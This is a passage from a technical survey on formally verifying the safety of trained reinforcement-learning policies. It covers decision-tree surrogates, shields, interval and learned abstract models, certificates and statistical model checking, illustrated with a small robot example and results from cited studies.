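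Suppose the robot's sensor can confuse positions 0 and 1. The learned policy goes slow when the sensor reads 0 and fast when it reads 1, so the robot may go slow or fast at either position. At position 2 the sensor is reliable and the robot goes fast. If the sensor reads 1 at both positions 0 and 1, the robot crashes with probability 0.20, which violates the bound of 0.15. The violating strategy is now a pattern of sensor errors, and a tree with one test describes it: the sensor misreads the position if x = 0 and reads it correctly otherwise. This is more useful to an engineer than a tree for the robot's worst behaviour, because it describes a fault that could make this policy unsafe.

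In *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) define this construction for any state variable. They divide the variable's values into groups. In each state, the new policy may take any action that the original policy would take for some value in the same group, with all other variables unchanged. Model checking the resulting MDP gives the best and worst cases. For the robot with positions 0 and 1 in one group, these are crash probabilities of 0 and 0.20.

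The bridge study contains a weaker test of this kind. Gross sorted the ratings of bridge 1 into three groups and always fed the network the same representative value for each group. The probability of failure hardly changed (0.03542 instead of 0.03547). The model is still a Markov chain, because the reading in each state is fixed. Inspectors' ratings of the same component can differ by several points, so a stricter test would let the reading be any value in the group and look for the worst case.

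The worst case can be far too pessimistic. If the robot's sensor misreads position 0 at random one time in ten, and is otherwise correct, the robot reaches position 1 with probability 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.14. It then crashes with probability 0.14 × 0.4 = 0.056, well within the bound. When the error rates are known, the model should include them as probabilities. Open choices are for errors whose rates are unknown or that somebody might cause on purpose.

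The 2025 paper by Gross and colleagues also shows that the result of a check in one model may not hold in another. They trained several networks on the same data and found some that behave identically in the model but rely on different inputs. Model checking gives these networks the same score on every property of the chain. When the environment changed, combining such networks could work better than using just one, which means they no longer all made the same decisions.

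### Testing the most important decisions first

An auditor may not need to query the network everywhere. Pranger, Chockler and colleagues (2024), in *Test Where Decisions Matter*, rank the states by how much depends on the decision there, and query the policy in the highest-ranked states first. In all other states, the choice stays open. Their algorithm repeats these steps:

1. Compute the lowest and the highest probability of a violation from each state, over all the choices still open.
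2. Mark a state as safe if even the highest probability meets the bound, and as unsafe if even the lowest exceeds it.
3. Stop if the two probabilities are close together in every state.
4. Rank the states. A state's rank is the largest difference that one decision there makes to the lowest risk that is still achievable afterwards.
5. Query the policy in the top states, delete the actions it does not take there, and start again.

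The true probability lies between the two numbers, so the guarantee holds even if the algorithm stops early. Each query can only narrow the range. The rank resembles the cost of error from the earlier sections, but it assumes the safest possible behaviour after the decision rather than the most dangerous.

For the robot, the ranks at the start are 0 at position 0, 0.4 at position 1 and 0.2 at position 2. Position 0 has rank 0 because a robot that goes fast there can still avoid every crash by going slow at position 1. With one query per round, the algorithm examines the policy "slow, fast, fast" as follows:

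| Latest answer | Crash probability from x = 0 | From x = 1 | From x = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 to 0.21 | 0 to 0.42 | 0 to 0.20 |
| fast at x = 1 | 0.04 to 0.21 | 0.40 to 0.42 | 0 to 0.20 |
| fast at x = 2 | 0.04 to 0.20 | 0.40 | 0 |
| slow at x = 0 | 0.04 | 0.40 | 0 |

The algorithm needs all three queries to confirm that the policy meets the bound of 0.15 from position 0. A single query at position 0 would have been enough. Once the auditor knows that the policy goes slow there, the crash probability can be at most 0.1 × 0.42 = 0.042, whatever the network does at the other positions. (If the answer had been "fast", the range would have stayed at 0 to 0.21.)

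The algorithm checks position 0 last because it is designed to evaluate every state as a possible starting point. It finds that a robot starting at position 1 would be unsafe, which an auditor who queried only position 0 would not know. The ranking is therefore better suited to finding a policy's weaknesses across states than to checking one bound from one initial state.

For that narrower purpose, the auditor could use a violating strategy to choose the queries. Before any query, the worst strategy is fast, fast, slow, and all of its crashing runs pass through positions 0 and 1. The auditor would query the network at those positions, starting with position 0. The network goes slow there, which rules out this strategy, and the model checker finds no other that violates the bound. In a large model, a small decision tree for the violating strategy would help by showing the auditor which kinds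 of states to query.

#### Experiments

Pranger and colleagues first used a small grid with 196 states, where an agent has to avoid lava surrounded by slippery tiles. They tested a policy that had always started from the same place in training. The algorithm classified every state with 33 queries, finding 145 safe and 51 unsafe. When it chose states at random instead, it had to query nearly all of them. A second policy, trained from random starting points, was safe in every state where safety was possible, and the algorithm confirmed this in a single round.

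The next test used a model of a drone flying between buildings in the wind, with 25,517 states and a required safety of at least 95%. Policies for light wind were safe wherever a safe choice existed. At the two strongest wind settings, the algorithm found 15 and 775 states where the policy failed even though a safe choice was available. These policies came from a method designed to produce safe controllers. At one of the lighter settings, the whole analysis took 270 seconds with the ranking and 1,793 seconds with random choices.

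For a skiing game with about 2.2 million states, Pranger and colleagues grouped similar states and tested only a fifth of each group. The program labeled a whole group safe if every test succeeded and unsafe if any test failed. This needed up to five times fewer tests than checking states one by one, but it gives up the guarantee, because an untested state in a "safe" group may be unsafe. The program can also label safe states unsafe if another state in their group fails a test.

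Other methods use the network's own estimates to rank decisions without a model. *Co-Activation Graph Analysis of Safety-Verified and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Gross and Spieker, 2025) describes a common measure that counts a state as critical if the network's highest and lowest action scores are far apart. *Know your Trajectory* (2025) multiplies a similar difference by a measure of how strongly the agent is drawn to its goal, and uses the result to find the most significant runs. Such rankings take little computation, but they rely on the same estimates that an audit is supposed to test. If a network has not learned that an action is dangerous, it gives the action a good score, and the state looks unimportant.

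### Trees that describe a shield

An alternative to testing a policy is to stop it from taking dangerous actions with a shield, a filter that checks each action against a model and blocks those that are too risky. Like a violating strategy, a shield is often a table with thousands of rows. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) uses small decision trees to describe shields.

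Their shield computes the risk of an action as the probability of a violation if the agent takes this action and behaves as safely as possible afterwards. It allows the action if the risk is at most a chosen threshold. If every action's risk exceeds the threshold, it allows only the safest one. For the robot with a threshold of 0.15, going fast at position 1 has a risk of 0.4 and going slow at position 2 has a risk of 0.2, so the shield blocks both. At position 0 it allows both actions. The learned policy would have to change only its decision at position 1 and would then never crash.

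Rieder and colleagues explain the shield in three stages:

- One tree sorts states into four categories: safe (the shield allows every action), critical (it blocks some), dangerous (every action is too risky) and unsafe (the violation has already happened).
- For each critical or dangerous leaf of this tree, another tree gives the actions that the shield allows.
- If a user asks why the shield blocks an action, the program builds a counterexample from the most probable runs after that action, as Han and colleagues do, and draws it as a tree.

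In one frozen-lake example with a threshold of 0.075, the shield blocks a move north, and the runs in the tree have a total probability of 0.08.

The table below gives the sizes for a highway simulation and for an aircraft that must follow a centre line on the ground. All trees are exact, and the last column is an average.

| Task | Entries in the shield | One tree for everything | Tree of categories | Tree of allowed actions |
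|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 lanes, fixed speed | 358 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| 2 lanes, variable speed | 3,553 | 113 | 9 | 33 |
| 3 lanes, fixed speed | 8,355 | 18 | 17 | 2.5 |
| 3 lanes, variable speed | 232,216 | 555 | 57 | 45.1 |
| Aircraft, version 1 | 1,105 | 39 | 21 | 6 |
| Aircraft, version 2 | 1,107 | 37 | 33 | 5 |

Splitting the decision into stages reduces the total tree size mainly when speed is variable. With three lanes, the two trees together have about 102 nodes on average, compared with 555 for the single tree. In three of the six tasks, the two trees together are slightly larger than the single one. The trees are probably compact in large part because people supplied some of the tests, such as those on the distance to the nearest car. Rieder and colleagues measure explainability by the number of nodes and leave a user study to future work.

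The trees describe which actions the shield permits, and the network chooses among them. If the threshold is above zero, the small risks of permitted actions can add up. Suppose one action crashes with probability 0.1 and otherwise returns to the same state, while another stops safely. A shield with a threshold of 0.15 always allows the first action, because it calculates the risk as if the agent will act safely afterwards. But an agent that keeps repeating this action will eventually crash with probability 1. An auditor can detect this problem by removing the blocked actions from the MDP and computing the highest crash probability that remains. If it exceeds the bound, the shield does not prevent every violating strategy, and the auditor still has to check whether the trained policy follows one.

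## Trees that imitate a trained network, and what their agreement proves

An auditor who wants a readable account of a learned policy can train a decision tree to imitate it. This surrogate tree describes the policy's ordinary behaviour by giving the action that the network would probably take in each state. A model checker can compute the probability that the tree's strategy reaches a bad state. Whether this probability is informative about the network depends on where the tree and the network disagree and how much those decisions matter.

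### How VIPER extracts a tree

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced VIPER, which later work still uses as the standard of comparison. It needs the trained network, called the teacher, and a Q-function, which estimates the total future reward of each action in each state. It then works as follows:

1. Run the teacher and record every state it visits, together with the action it takes.
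2. Draw training examples from the record, choosing each state with a probability proportional to its weight. The weight is the Q-value of the teacher's action minus the Q-value of the worst action.
3. Fit a tree to these examples with CART, a standard tree learner.
4. Run the new tree. Label each state it visits with the action the teacher would have taken there, and add these examples to the record.
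5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times and keep the tree that performs best.

Step 4 is there because one wrong move can take the tree to a state the teacher never visits, and the teacher's own runs contain no example of how to recover from there.

The weight in step 2 is close to the cost of error from the earlier sections, with reward in place of the crash probability. Bastani and colleagues use a corridor to show why the weight is needed. The teacher walks left and, one step before the end, turns down to collect the largest reward. A policy of always going left differs from the teacher's only at the turn, but it misses the reward and earns nothing. Always going right earns nearly as much as the teacher does, from a reward at the other end, even though it differs from the teacher's policy almost everywhere. A learner that only counts agreements would select "always left". The weights also made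 the trees smaller in the video game Pong, where VIPER needed 769 nodes to play perfectly and the same procedure without weights needed 7,967.

These weights suit someone who wants a tree that performs well, but they can mislead an auditor. Suppose the robot's learned policy is again slow, fast, fast, and the Q-values measure only how well an action avoids crashes. At x = 1 the policy already takes the worst action, so the weight there is 0 and VIPER never draws that state as an example. The weights at positions 0 and 2 are 0.16 and 0.20, and the policy visits them with probability 1 and 0.01. The tree "always slow" therefore agrees with the policy on 0.16 of a total weight of 0.162, or 99%, yet it never crashes, because it omits the one decision that makes the policy dangerous. An auditor could instead weight each state by the gap between its highest and lowest Q-values, which is 0.40 at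 x = 1.

Some networks have no Q-function and only output a probability for each action. For these, VIPER uses the logarithms of the probabilities, so the weights reflect how probable the network makes its chosen action relative to the others, rather than how much reward depends on the choice.

### What the 2018 study verified

Bastani and colleagues wanted trees because solvers can analyse them quickly. One test was a simplified Pong in which a paddle has to keep a ball in play. The network and the 31-node tree extracted from it both played perfectly in 50 test games. The researchers then wrote the physics and the tree as one logical formula and used the solver Z3 to check whether the ball could ever get past the paddle. They found that when the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle moved back and forth and might miss it.

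Bastani and colleagues found two repairs, adding one test at the top of the tree or making the paddle slightly longer. They then used Z3 to prove that the tree never loses with either repair. The network did not have this fault, but they could not tell whether it had others. The check had therefore found a real fault in the tree and led to a proof, but as an audit of the network it had produced a false alarm and no assurance.

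Their other results are narrower. For a cart that balances a pole, the researchers used Z3 to prove a three-node tree safe for ten time steps, using a linear approximation of the physics. A perfect test score did not imply stability, which means that the system settles at its target. Both the network and its tree kept the pole up in every test, but neither was stable. To prove stability, the researchers had to train another tree to imitate a classical controller, and the proof holds only close to the upright position.

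### The same fidelity, different risks

Studies usually report how well a tree imitates a network as its fidelity, the share of cases in which the two choose the same action. The cases can be states, each counted once, or visits, so that frequent states count more. For the robot's learned policy, the expected visits to the three positions are 1, 0.1 and 0.01. Its true crash probability is 0.04. The table compares it with four possible surrogates:

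| Surrogate (actions at x = 0, 1, 2) | Agreement by state | Agreement by visit | Crash probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| slow, slow, slow | 33% | 90% | 0 |
| slow, slow, fast | 67% | 91% | 0 |
| slow, fast, slow | 67% | 99% | 0.042 |
| fast, fast, fast | 67% | 10% | 0.20 |

The surrogate "always slow" agrees with the policy on 90% of visits, but an auditor who checked that surrogate would conclude that the robot never crashes. "Always fast" agrees with the policy in two of the three states but is five times as likely to crash. Three of the surrogates agree with the policy in the same number of states, yet their crash probabilities range from 0 to 0.20.

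Counting visits works better here, but it can give little weight to the states where the policy fails. All the policy's crashes happen at x = 1, which accounts for only 9% of its visits. The safer a policy is, the smaller the share of its visits that lead to failure, and the less a tree's measured agreement falls when it gets them wrong.

Qian and colleagues encountered this problem with a network that lands a simulated spacecraft. Their tree chose the same action as the network in 78% of states, and a logistic regression, a simpler statistical model, did so in 73%. But the tree earned only 46% of the network's return (its total reward), while the regression earned 198%. Neither model describes the network well, and the tree performs far worse despite its higher fidelity. Qian and colleagues therefore treat return as the main measure and fidelity as a secondary one. In two of their video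 games, one of the networks always took the same action, so every surrogate matched it perfectly and the comparison was uninformative.

A tree can also match a network closely on recorded states but behave differently when it is in control. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a tree that imitates a network for balancing a pole. The network varies its force smoothly, while each leaf of the tree applies a fixed force. On recorded states, the tree's forces are close to the network's. When the tree is in control, it keeps the pole up by switching rapidly between forces, which a real motor might not withstand.

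### When a verdict carries over

A tree and a policy behave alike until they first reach a state where they disagree. Up to that point, every run has the same probability under both. Let h(d) be the probability that a run's first disagreement happens in state d. Runs without a disagreement contribute equally to both crash probabilities, so only the runs that reach some d can make a difference. From d onwards, the two crash probabilities can differ by at most the agency of d, which is the gap between the highest and the lowest probability that any strategy achieves from there. Adding this up gives

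|risk of policy − risk of tree| ≤ Σ h(d) · agency(d) ≤ h · A,

where h is the probability of reaching any disagreement and A is the largest agency among the states where the two disagree.

"Always slow" and the learned policy disagree at positions 1 and 2. A run reaches one of these positions with probability 0.1, and the largest agency there is 0.42, so the two crash probabilities differ by at most 0.1 × 0.42 = 0.042. The tree's crash probability is 0, so the policy's is at most 0.042, which is within the bound of 0.15. The policy's actual crash probability is 0.04, so the tree underestimates it but still gives the correct verdict on the bound.

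| Surrogate | Its risk | h | A | The policy's risk must lie in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| slow, slow, slow | 0 | 0.1 | 0.42 | 0 to 0.042 |
| slow, fast, slow | 0.042 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.040 to 0.044 |
| fast, fast, fast | 0.20 | 1 | 0.21 | 0 to 0.41 |

The tree's "safe" verdict also holds for the policy if the tree's risk plus h · A is at most the permitted bound, and its "unsafe" verdict also holds if the risk minus h · A is above the bound. "Always fast" violates the bound of 0.15, but this proves nothing about the policy, because the two disagree at the first step.

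One can estimate h without knowing the transition probabilities by running either the tree or the network, comparing their actions at every step and stopping at the first difference. Computing the agency requires those probabilities, but one can use its largest possible value, 1, instead.

Bastani and colleagues also proved an exact formula for the difference in reward between the tree and the policy. Applied to risk, it gives the difference between their crash probabilities. For each state the tree visits, the formula uses the change in crash probability if the policy took the tree's action once and then continued in its own way. It adds up these changes, weighted by how often the tree visits each state. "Always fast" changes the risk only at x = 0, from 0.04 to 0.20, and the difference is indeed 0.16. But an auditor who could use the formula would not need the tree, because the formula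 requires the policy's own risk from every state.

The bound can be loose in practice because agency allows for the worst possible behaviour after a disagreement. A car can be driven into a wall from almost anywhere, so its agency is close to 1 in almost every state, even if both the network and the tree would drive sensibly from there. In such an environment, the bound is useful only if disagreements are rare over whole runs. Pranger and colleagues query the network in selected states and leave the other choices open, which can give a tighter result.

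### High fidelity over long runs

Even if a tree rarely disagrees with its network at any one step, almost every run can contain a disagreement. This issue arises in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (Farooq and Iqbal, 2026), which studies five simulated drones that exchange messages while looking for three targets on a grid. Farooq and Iqbal used trees because they considered the usual method, querying the network in every reachable state, unsuitable for agents that communicate. Each drone's tree had about 1,800 tests and agreed with its network on 97.9% of held-out examples. Trees that could use only the raw observations reached 78.2%, so most of the improvement over them came from features the researchers had designed, such as the distance to the nearest target.

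Farooq and Iqbal prove that the network's risk is at most the tree's risk plus the number of steps times the rate of disagreement. This is a weaker form of the bound above, with the agency replaced by 1 and h by the expected number of disagreements in a run. With 200 steps and a disagreement rate of 2.1%, the added term is 4.2. As they acknowledge, this makes the bound trivial, since no probability exceeds 1. Using h itself would hardly help. If disagreements occurred independently at each step, a run of 200 steps would contain at least one with probability 1 − 0.979²⁰⁰ = 0.986.

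They therefore compared the trees with the networks in 10,000 simulated episodes:

| Event | Trees, by model checking | Networks, by simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Two drones collide | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| A drone leaves the permitted area | 2.1% | 1.8% |
| The drones capture at least one target | 97.8% | 98.4% |
| The drones capture all targets | 43.8% | 48.2% |

The safety figures are close partly because only 7% of the disagreements occurred when another drone was within two cells, where a wrong move could cause a collision. Most occurred in crowded regions, where the messages are more complicated. The agreement on safety therefore depended on where the disagreements occurred, which the 97.9% fidelity does not measure.

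The simulation also weakens the case for verifying the trees, because it shows directly that the networks' collision rate is far below the permitted 1%. The model that Farooq and Iqbal checked contains further approximations, such as estimates of how neighbouring drones behave, and they state that they verified an abstraction, not the networks. The trees are more useful as a guide to the policy's decisions. From each large tree, one can extract a part with 8 to 15 nodes that leads to the leaves where collisions are most likely.

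### Small trees imitate badly

A tree with thousands of nodes can imitate a network closely, and a reader can always trace the tests that led to an action, but nobody can work through the whole tree by hand. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* makes this objection to VIPER. If the tree's size is limited, however, *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) points out that the extracted tree performs poorly when no tree of the permitted size approximates the teacher well.

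Vos and Verwer gave VIPER an optimal teacher with exact Q-values and compared its trees of depth 3 with those of OMDT, their integer program, which does not imitate a teacher. After up to two hours per run, OMDT's average score was higher in eight of 13 environments, equal in three and lower in two, including tic-tac-toe, which was too large for OMDT to handle in that time.

On the frozen lake with 144 cells, VIPER's tree reached the goal in only 11% of runs, against 66% for OMDT's tree and 92% for the teacher. The teacher often crosses the right side of the lake, so VIPER used some of its few leaves to imitate the teacher's moves there. But its tree usually fell into a hole on the left side first, because it had too few leaves there to avoid the holes. OMDT used its leaves on cells that its own tree would reach.

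More training would not solve this, because the teacher's strategy does not fit into seven tests. An auditor cannot treat a tree that succeeds in 11% of runs as a description of a policy that succeeds in 92%. OMDT's tree does not describe the policy either, because it is a different strategy, though one that works well. Direct search is usually the better choice if the aim is to deploy a small tree and a finite model is available.

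### Pruning an extracted tree

Another approach is to extract a large tree and then cut it down. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* starts from trees with up to 1,024 leaves and compares three ways of doing this. One limits the depth, and another stops splitting where most examples already have the same action. The third runs the tree, counts how often each node is used and removes the least-used nodes in batches, keeping each change only if the average return stays above a set minimum. If a batch fails this test, the program splits it in half and tries each part, so that one essential node does not prevent the removal of the rest of its batch.

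The method based on use gave the best results in most environments. With all three methods, the return usually fell sharply once the trees shrank past a certain size, and it could vary erratically before that. For one version of the spacecraft task, the average return was 236 with 1,024 leaves, 138 with 116 leaves and 206 with 32 leaves. The standard deviations were between 91 and 164, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

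Pruning by use can hide a policy's failures from a safety audit. In the robot's tree "slow if x ≤ 0, otherwise fast", the leaf "fast" receives only 10% of the visits, so pruning would remove it first. The pruned tree is "always slow", which never crashes. The 2015 method for counterexamples avoids this problem because it counts visits only in runs that end in the bad state, and every such run passes through the leaf "fast". The floor on average return gives little protection, since a branch that handles a rare emergency may contribute almost nothing to the average.

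### Letting the tree act

All these difficulties come from checking one strategy and running another. They disappear if the tree itself controls the system, because any fault the check finds is then a real fault in the model, and a proof applies to the strategy in use. Running the tree usually sacrifices some performance. The scores below are average returns and are comparable only within a row.

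| Task | Network | Tree | Size of tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, 2018 | 21 | 21 | 769 nodes |
| Running robot, 2018 | 4,189 | 4,014 | 9,757 nodes |
| Running robot, 2026 | 8,898 | 5,023 | at most 1,024 leaves |
| Walking robot, 2026 | 3,917 | 1,815 | at most 1,024 leaves |
| Balancing a pole, 2026 | 500 | 488 | at most 1,024 leaves |
| Landing a spacecraft, 2026 | 149 | 233 | at most 1,024 leaves |

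The first two rows come from the VIPER study and the others from the pruning study, before any pruning. On simple tasks, the trees lost little or no performance. For the robots with many joints, the loss was 4% with a very large tree and about 50% with a smaller one, though the 2018 network was also a weaker one to match. In the last row, the tree outperformed the network it imitated. This is good in a controller but would be a warning sign in a surrogate, because the tree and the network evidently behave differently.

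A tree with a high return may still be unsafe. König, Marton and colleagues (2026), in *VESPA*, checked six trees that balance a pole almost perfectly, three extracted with VIPER and three trained directly by reinforcement learning. All six passed a check of ten steps, the length that Bastani and colleagues had used. None passed a check of 200 steps, and one passed only 27. For one of the VIPER trees, the researchers tried 100 million starting positions and found 12 from which it fails. A test of 1,000 episodes would have about one chance in 8,000 of meeting such a start. (If all starts are equally likely, this tree would still satisfy any ordinary bound on the probability of failure. König and colleagues set a stricter requirement, that no start may lead to failure.)

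The VESPA tool uses failed safety checks to improve the tree. It represents the possible starting states as a box, with a range for each variable, and cuts the box wherever the tree's tests divide it, so that the tree chooses a single action for each piece. For each piece, it computes a new box containing all the states that action can lead to, then repeats the process for the next step. If no box ever leaves the safe region, the tree is safe. If one does, the tree may be unsafe, or the box may include unsafe states that the tree can't actually reach. The tool then traces the failure back to earlier states and trains the tree further, starting half the practice runs from those states, before checking it again.

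In a task where a car has to rock its way out of a valley within 200 steps, this produced a proof for every starting position in 53 of 60 attempts. Without the traced-back starts, the same procedure succeeded in 46, so repeated training and checking accounts for most of the success. The average return also rose, from 84 to 92. Balancing the pole was harder, and no tree was proved safe for all 200 steps. The average number of steps proved safe rose from 63.8 to at least 92.7, compared with 85.2 without the traced-back starts. The average return fell from 496 to 423 out of 500, probably because the practice runs ended at step 200 while the return covers 500 steps.

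The check ran out of memory in 40 of the 48 attempts with the pole, because each step can cut the boxes into more pieces. König and colleagues expect the computational effort to grow further with more variables and larger trees. The method also requires the equations of motion, so the proof holds for the real system only to the extent that those equations describe it accurately.

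## Policies whose states cannot be enumerated

A balancing pole has infinitely many positions, so nobody can query a policy in each of them. König and colleagues could still prove trees safe for many steps, because they knew the equations of motion and the trees tested named quantities such as the pole's angle. Many learned policies offer an auditor less than that. The methods of the earlier sections depend on four things, and any of them can be missing:

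| What is missing | Example | What no longer works |
|---|---|---|
| A finite set of states | A car's speed is a real number | Querying the network in every reachable state |
| Known transition probabilities | The auditor has only a simulator | Computing values, or the exact probability for a tree |
| Named variables | The network sees a camera image | Tests that a reader can understand |
| Choices that depend only on the current state | The network remembers earlier observations | Looking up one action per state |

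Dividing continuous variables into intervals groups many states into one cell, and the policy may act differently across them. For example, two cars in the same cell can have slightly different speeds, and the policy may brake one and accelerate the other. The number of cells is less of an obstacle. Ten variables with 20 intervals each give 20¹⁰, or about 10¹³, cells, but Brázdil and colleagues found a violating strategy in a model that large by exploring a tiny part of it.

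### Cells with probability intervals

Bacci and Parker (2022), in *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give each cell a range of probabilities to cover such differences. They study policies that choose at random, where a neural network computes the probability of each action. The environment is known and deterministic, so all the randomness comes from the policy. To bound the probability that the policy fails within k steps, their program works as follows:

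1. Begin with a cell that contains all possible starting states.
2. Compute a lower and an upper bound on the probability of each action anywhere in the cell. This uses mixed-integer linear programming on the network's weights.
3. If the range for some action is too wide, split the cell and repeat step 2 for each piece. Samples of the network's behaviour inside the cell suggest where to split.
4. For each piece and action, compute a new cell that contains every state the action can lead to.
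5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for k steps, then compute the highest failure probability that the ranges allow.

The result is an interval MDP, whose transitions have ranges of probabilities instead of single numbers. Bacci and Parker solve it with an extension of PRISM, and they proved that the computed probability is never below the policy's true failure probability. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) describes support for such models in Storm.

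The calculated crash probability can be far above the true one. Suppose that a policy accelerates with a probability between 0.05 and 0.10 everywhere in a cell, that accelerating there causes a crash, and that braking keeps the car in the cell. The calculation has to use 0.10 at every step, which gives a crash probability of 1 − 0.9⁷ = 0.52 after seven steps. If the car stays where the probability of accelerating is 0.05, the true figure is 0.30. Smaller cells narrow the gap but take longer to compute.

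The effect is large in practice. The table gives several upper bounds that Bacci and Parker computed for seven steps of cruise control, where failure means running into the car in front. "Merging" means the program reuses an earlier cell if that cell contains the new one.

| Shape of cells | Widest range allowed | Merging | Upper bound | Abstract states | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangles | 0.5 | yes | 0.62 | 3,776 | 29 |
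| Rectangles | 0.33 | yes | 0.084 | 10,702 | 85 |
| Octagons | 0.33 | yes | 0.078 | 6,394 | 60 |
| Octagons | 0.33 | no | 0.031 | 16,899 | 152 |

The true probability is at most 0.031, so nearly all of the 0.62 in the top row comes from the cells. If the permitted limit were 0.05, only the bound in the bottom row would prove that the policy meets it. The other bounds are too high to prove this, and they can't prove a violation either, because the method gives no lower bound.

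With a time limit of three hours, Bacci and Parker could typically check horizons of up to 20 steps for a bouncing ball, seven for cruise control and six for an inverted pendulum. The networks had two hidden layers of 32 or 64 neurons, and the largest model had about 24,000 abstract states.

An interval MDP also has a worst strategy, but it chooses which piece of a cell the system is in and where in each range the probabilities lie, rather than the policy's actions. A decision tree for this strategy would show places where either the policy might be dangerous or the cells are too coarse. The auditor would have to run the policy from those places to tell which.

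### Learned finite models

If nobody knows the transition probabilities, a program can learn a finite model from runs. Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2021), in *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction*, train several neural networks together while a learned policy acts in its environment:

- An encoder turns each state into a string of 9 to 16 bits, so the finite model has between 512 and 65,536 states.
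- A transition model gives the probability of each next string.
- A simplified policy imitates the original one but sees only the string.
- A decoder turns a string back into typical values of the original inputs.

Some bits have a fixed meaning, such as "the system has failed", so a requirement about failure means the same thing in both models. A model checker can then compute the simplified policy's risk in the finite model, called a latent model.

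The guarantee depends on how well this model predicts the environment. At each step of a test run, one takes 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the string that actually came next. Let L be the average of these numbers over a long run. Delgrange and colleagues prove that, on average over the states the simplified policy visits, the discounted probability of reaching a bad state differs between the environment and the model by at most

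γL / (1 − γ),

apart from a small sampling error. In their experiments, L was between 0.2 and 0.6 in most cases. With γ = 0.99, even L = 0.2 gives a bound of 19.8, which is no help because probabilities never differ by more than 1. To bring the bound down to 0.05, L would have to be about 0.0005. With γ = 0.5 the bound equals L, but a failure after ten steps then counts for only 0.001.

Part of L comes from randomness in the transitions, not from error. When the robot goes fast at x = 0, it moves to 1 or stops safely, each with probability 0.5. A perfect model assigns probability 0.5 to whichever outcome occurs, so this step contributes 0.5 to L. Delgrange and colleagues point this out, but use the estimate because the exact error is intractable to compute from samples.

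By the paper's formula, about 33,000 steps are enough to estimate L to within 0.01 with 99.5% confidence. But the factor γ / (1 − γ) in the final bound also multiplies the sampling error, so with γ = 0.99, getting that bound to within 0.01 would take about 330 million steps.

An average over visited states also gives little assurance about rarely visited ones. Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, gives the example of a delivery robot trained mostly in a warehouse's main corridor. Its model predicts that a rarely used shortcut is safe, because the robot has never met the forklifts there. Delgrange describes current estimates of model error as conservative and often static. They can be too pessimistic about familiar places and still become invalid when the policy starts visiting new ones.

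The guarantee covers only the simplified policy. On five standard control tasks, this policy eventually earned about as much reward as the original, but policies with equal reward can differ in risk. The auditor must either deploy the simplified policy or bound the effect of its disagreements with the original, as with a surrogate tree. *Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs* (2023) replaced the training method with one that is up to ten times faster and generally gives better models, but the guarantee still covers only the simplified policy.

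### Neural certificates

A certificate can prove a bound for a continuous system without dividing its state space into cells. One kind is a function B that is at least 0 in every state and at least 1 in every bad state. Under the policy, the expected value of B in the next state must never exceed its value in the current state. The probability of ever reaching a bad state from s is then at most B(s).

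For the robot's learned policy (slow, fast, fast), one can choose B = 0.1, 0.5 and 0 at positions x = 0, 1 and 2, with B = 1 for a crash and B = 0 for a safe stop. The average of B over the next states is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 at x = 0, 0.4 at x = 1 and 0 at x = 2, so the test succeeds everywhere. This proves that the robot crashes with probability at most 0.1, within the bound of 0.15. The values of B did not have to be exact, since the true crash probability is 0.04.

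A continuous system has too many states for such a list, so researchers train a second neural network to supply B. They must then verify that network too, by proving that the inequality holds in every relevant state. Marzari and colleagues conclude that neural certificates change what must be verified but do not remove the need for verification. Delgrange adds that such methods have limited use in open-ended settings, because some need an accurate model of whatever affects safety, some need differentiable equations for the whole environment, and others become impractical for large problems.

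The most mature tools for neural networks check single decisions without modelling the dynamics. For example, they can check whether a robot ever chooses "forward" when an obstacle is directly ahead, for any sensor error up to a given size. As Marzari and colleagues note, a policy can do well on such checks at every step and still cause an accident, because small errors add up over a long run. A failed search for a certificate is also inconclusive, and it produces no violating strategy for a decision tree to summarise.

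### Estimating one policy's risk from runs

Statistical model checking does not require a model of the environment. The auditor runs the learned policy many times, counts the bad runs and computes a confidence interval for the probability of a bad run. The method works even if the policy uses images or memory, as long as the runs are independent and each run ends.

Auditing a policy by sampling can take many runs. If a policy fails with probability p, the probability that it completes n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.0001, this falls to 0.05 at n = 29,956, so the auditor needs about 30,000 failure-free runs to conclude, with 95% confidence, that the policy fails less than once in 10,000 runs. If one of the runs fails, the auditor needs about 47,000 runs in total. Making the limit ten times as strict requires ten times as many runs. In the study of blood platelets, Storm computed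 a failure probability of about 0.0000000003 for the best strategy. Confirming a number that small by sampling would take about ten billion runs.

For the robot's bound of 0.15, 19 runs without a crash are enough, because 0.85¹⁹ = 0.046. The learned policy crashes in 4% of runs, so it passes this test only 46% of the time. An auditor cannot repeat the test until the policy passes, because "always fast", which violates the bound, would pass about once in 70 attempts. The auditor has to fix the number of runs in advance or allow for repeated attempts in the calculation.

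### Searching for a worst strategy

A fixed policy induces a Markov chain, and each run is a fair sample from it, so the share of bad runs approaches the policy's true risk. The worst case is a maximum over all strategies, and the auditor must find the worst strategy before sampling from it. Many tools make the open choices uniformly at random by default. Under this default, the robot crashes with probability 0.0615, well below the bound, even though its worst strategy crashes with probability 0.21.

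D'Argenio, Hartmanns and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Objective Statistical Model Checking using Lightweight Strategy Sampling*, search by trying many random strategies. Storing a strategy as a table would use too much memory, so each one is represented by a 32-bit number. When a run reaches a state with k actions, the program hashes this number together with the state, divides the result by k, and uses the remainder to select the action. The same number always gives the same action in the same state, so it defines a complete strategy in constant memory.

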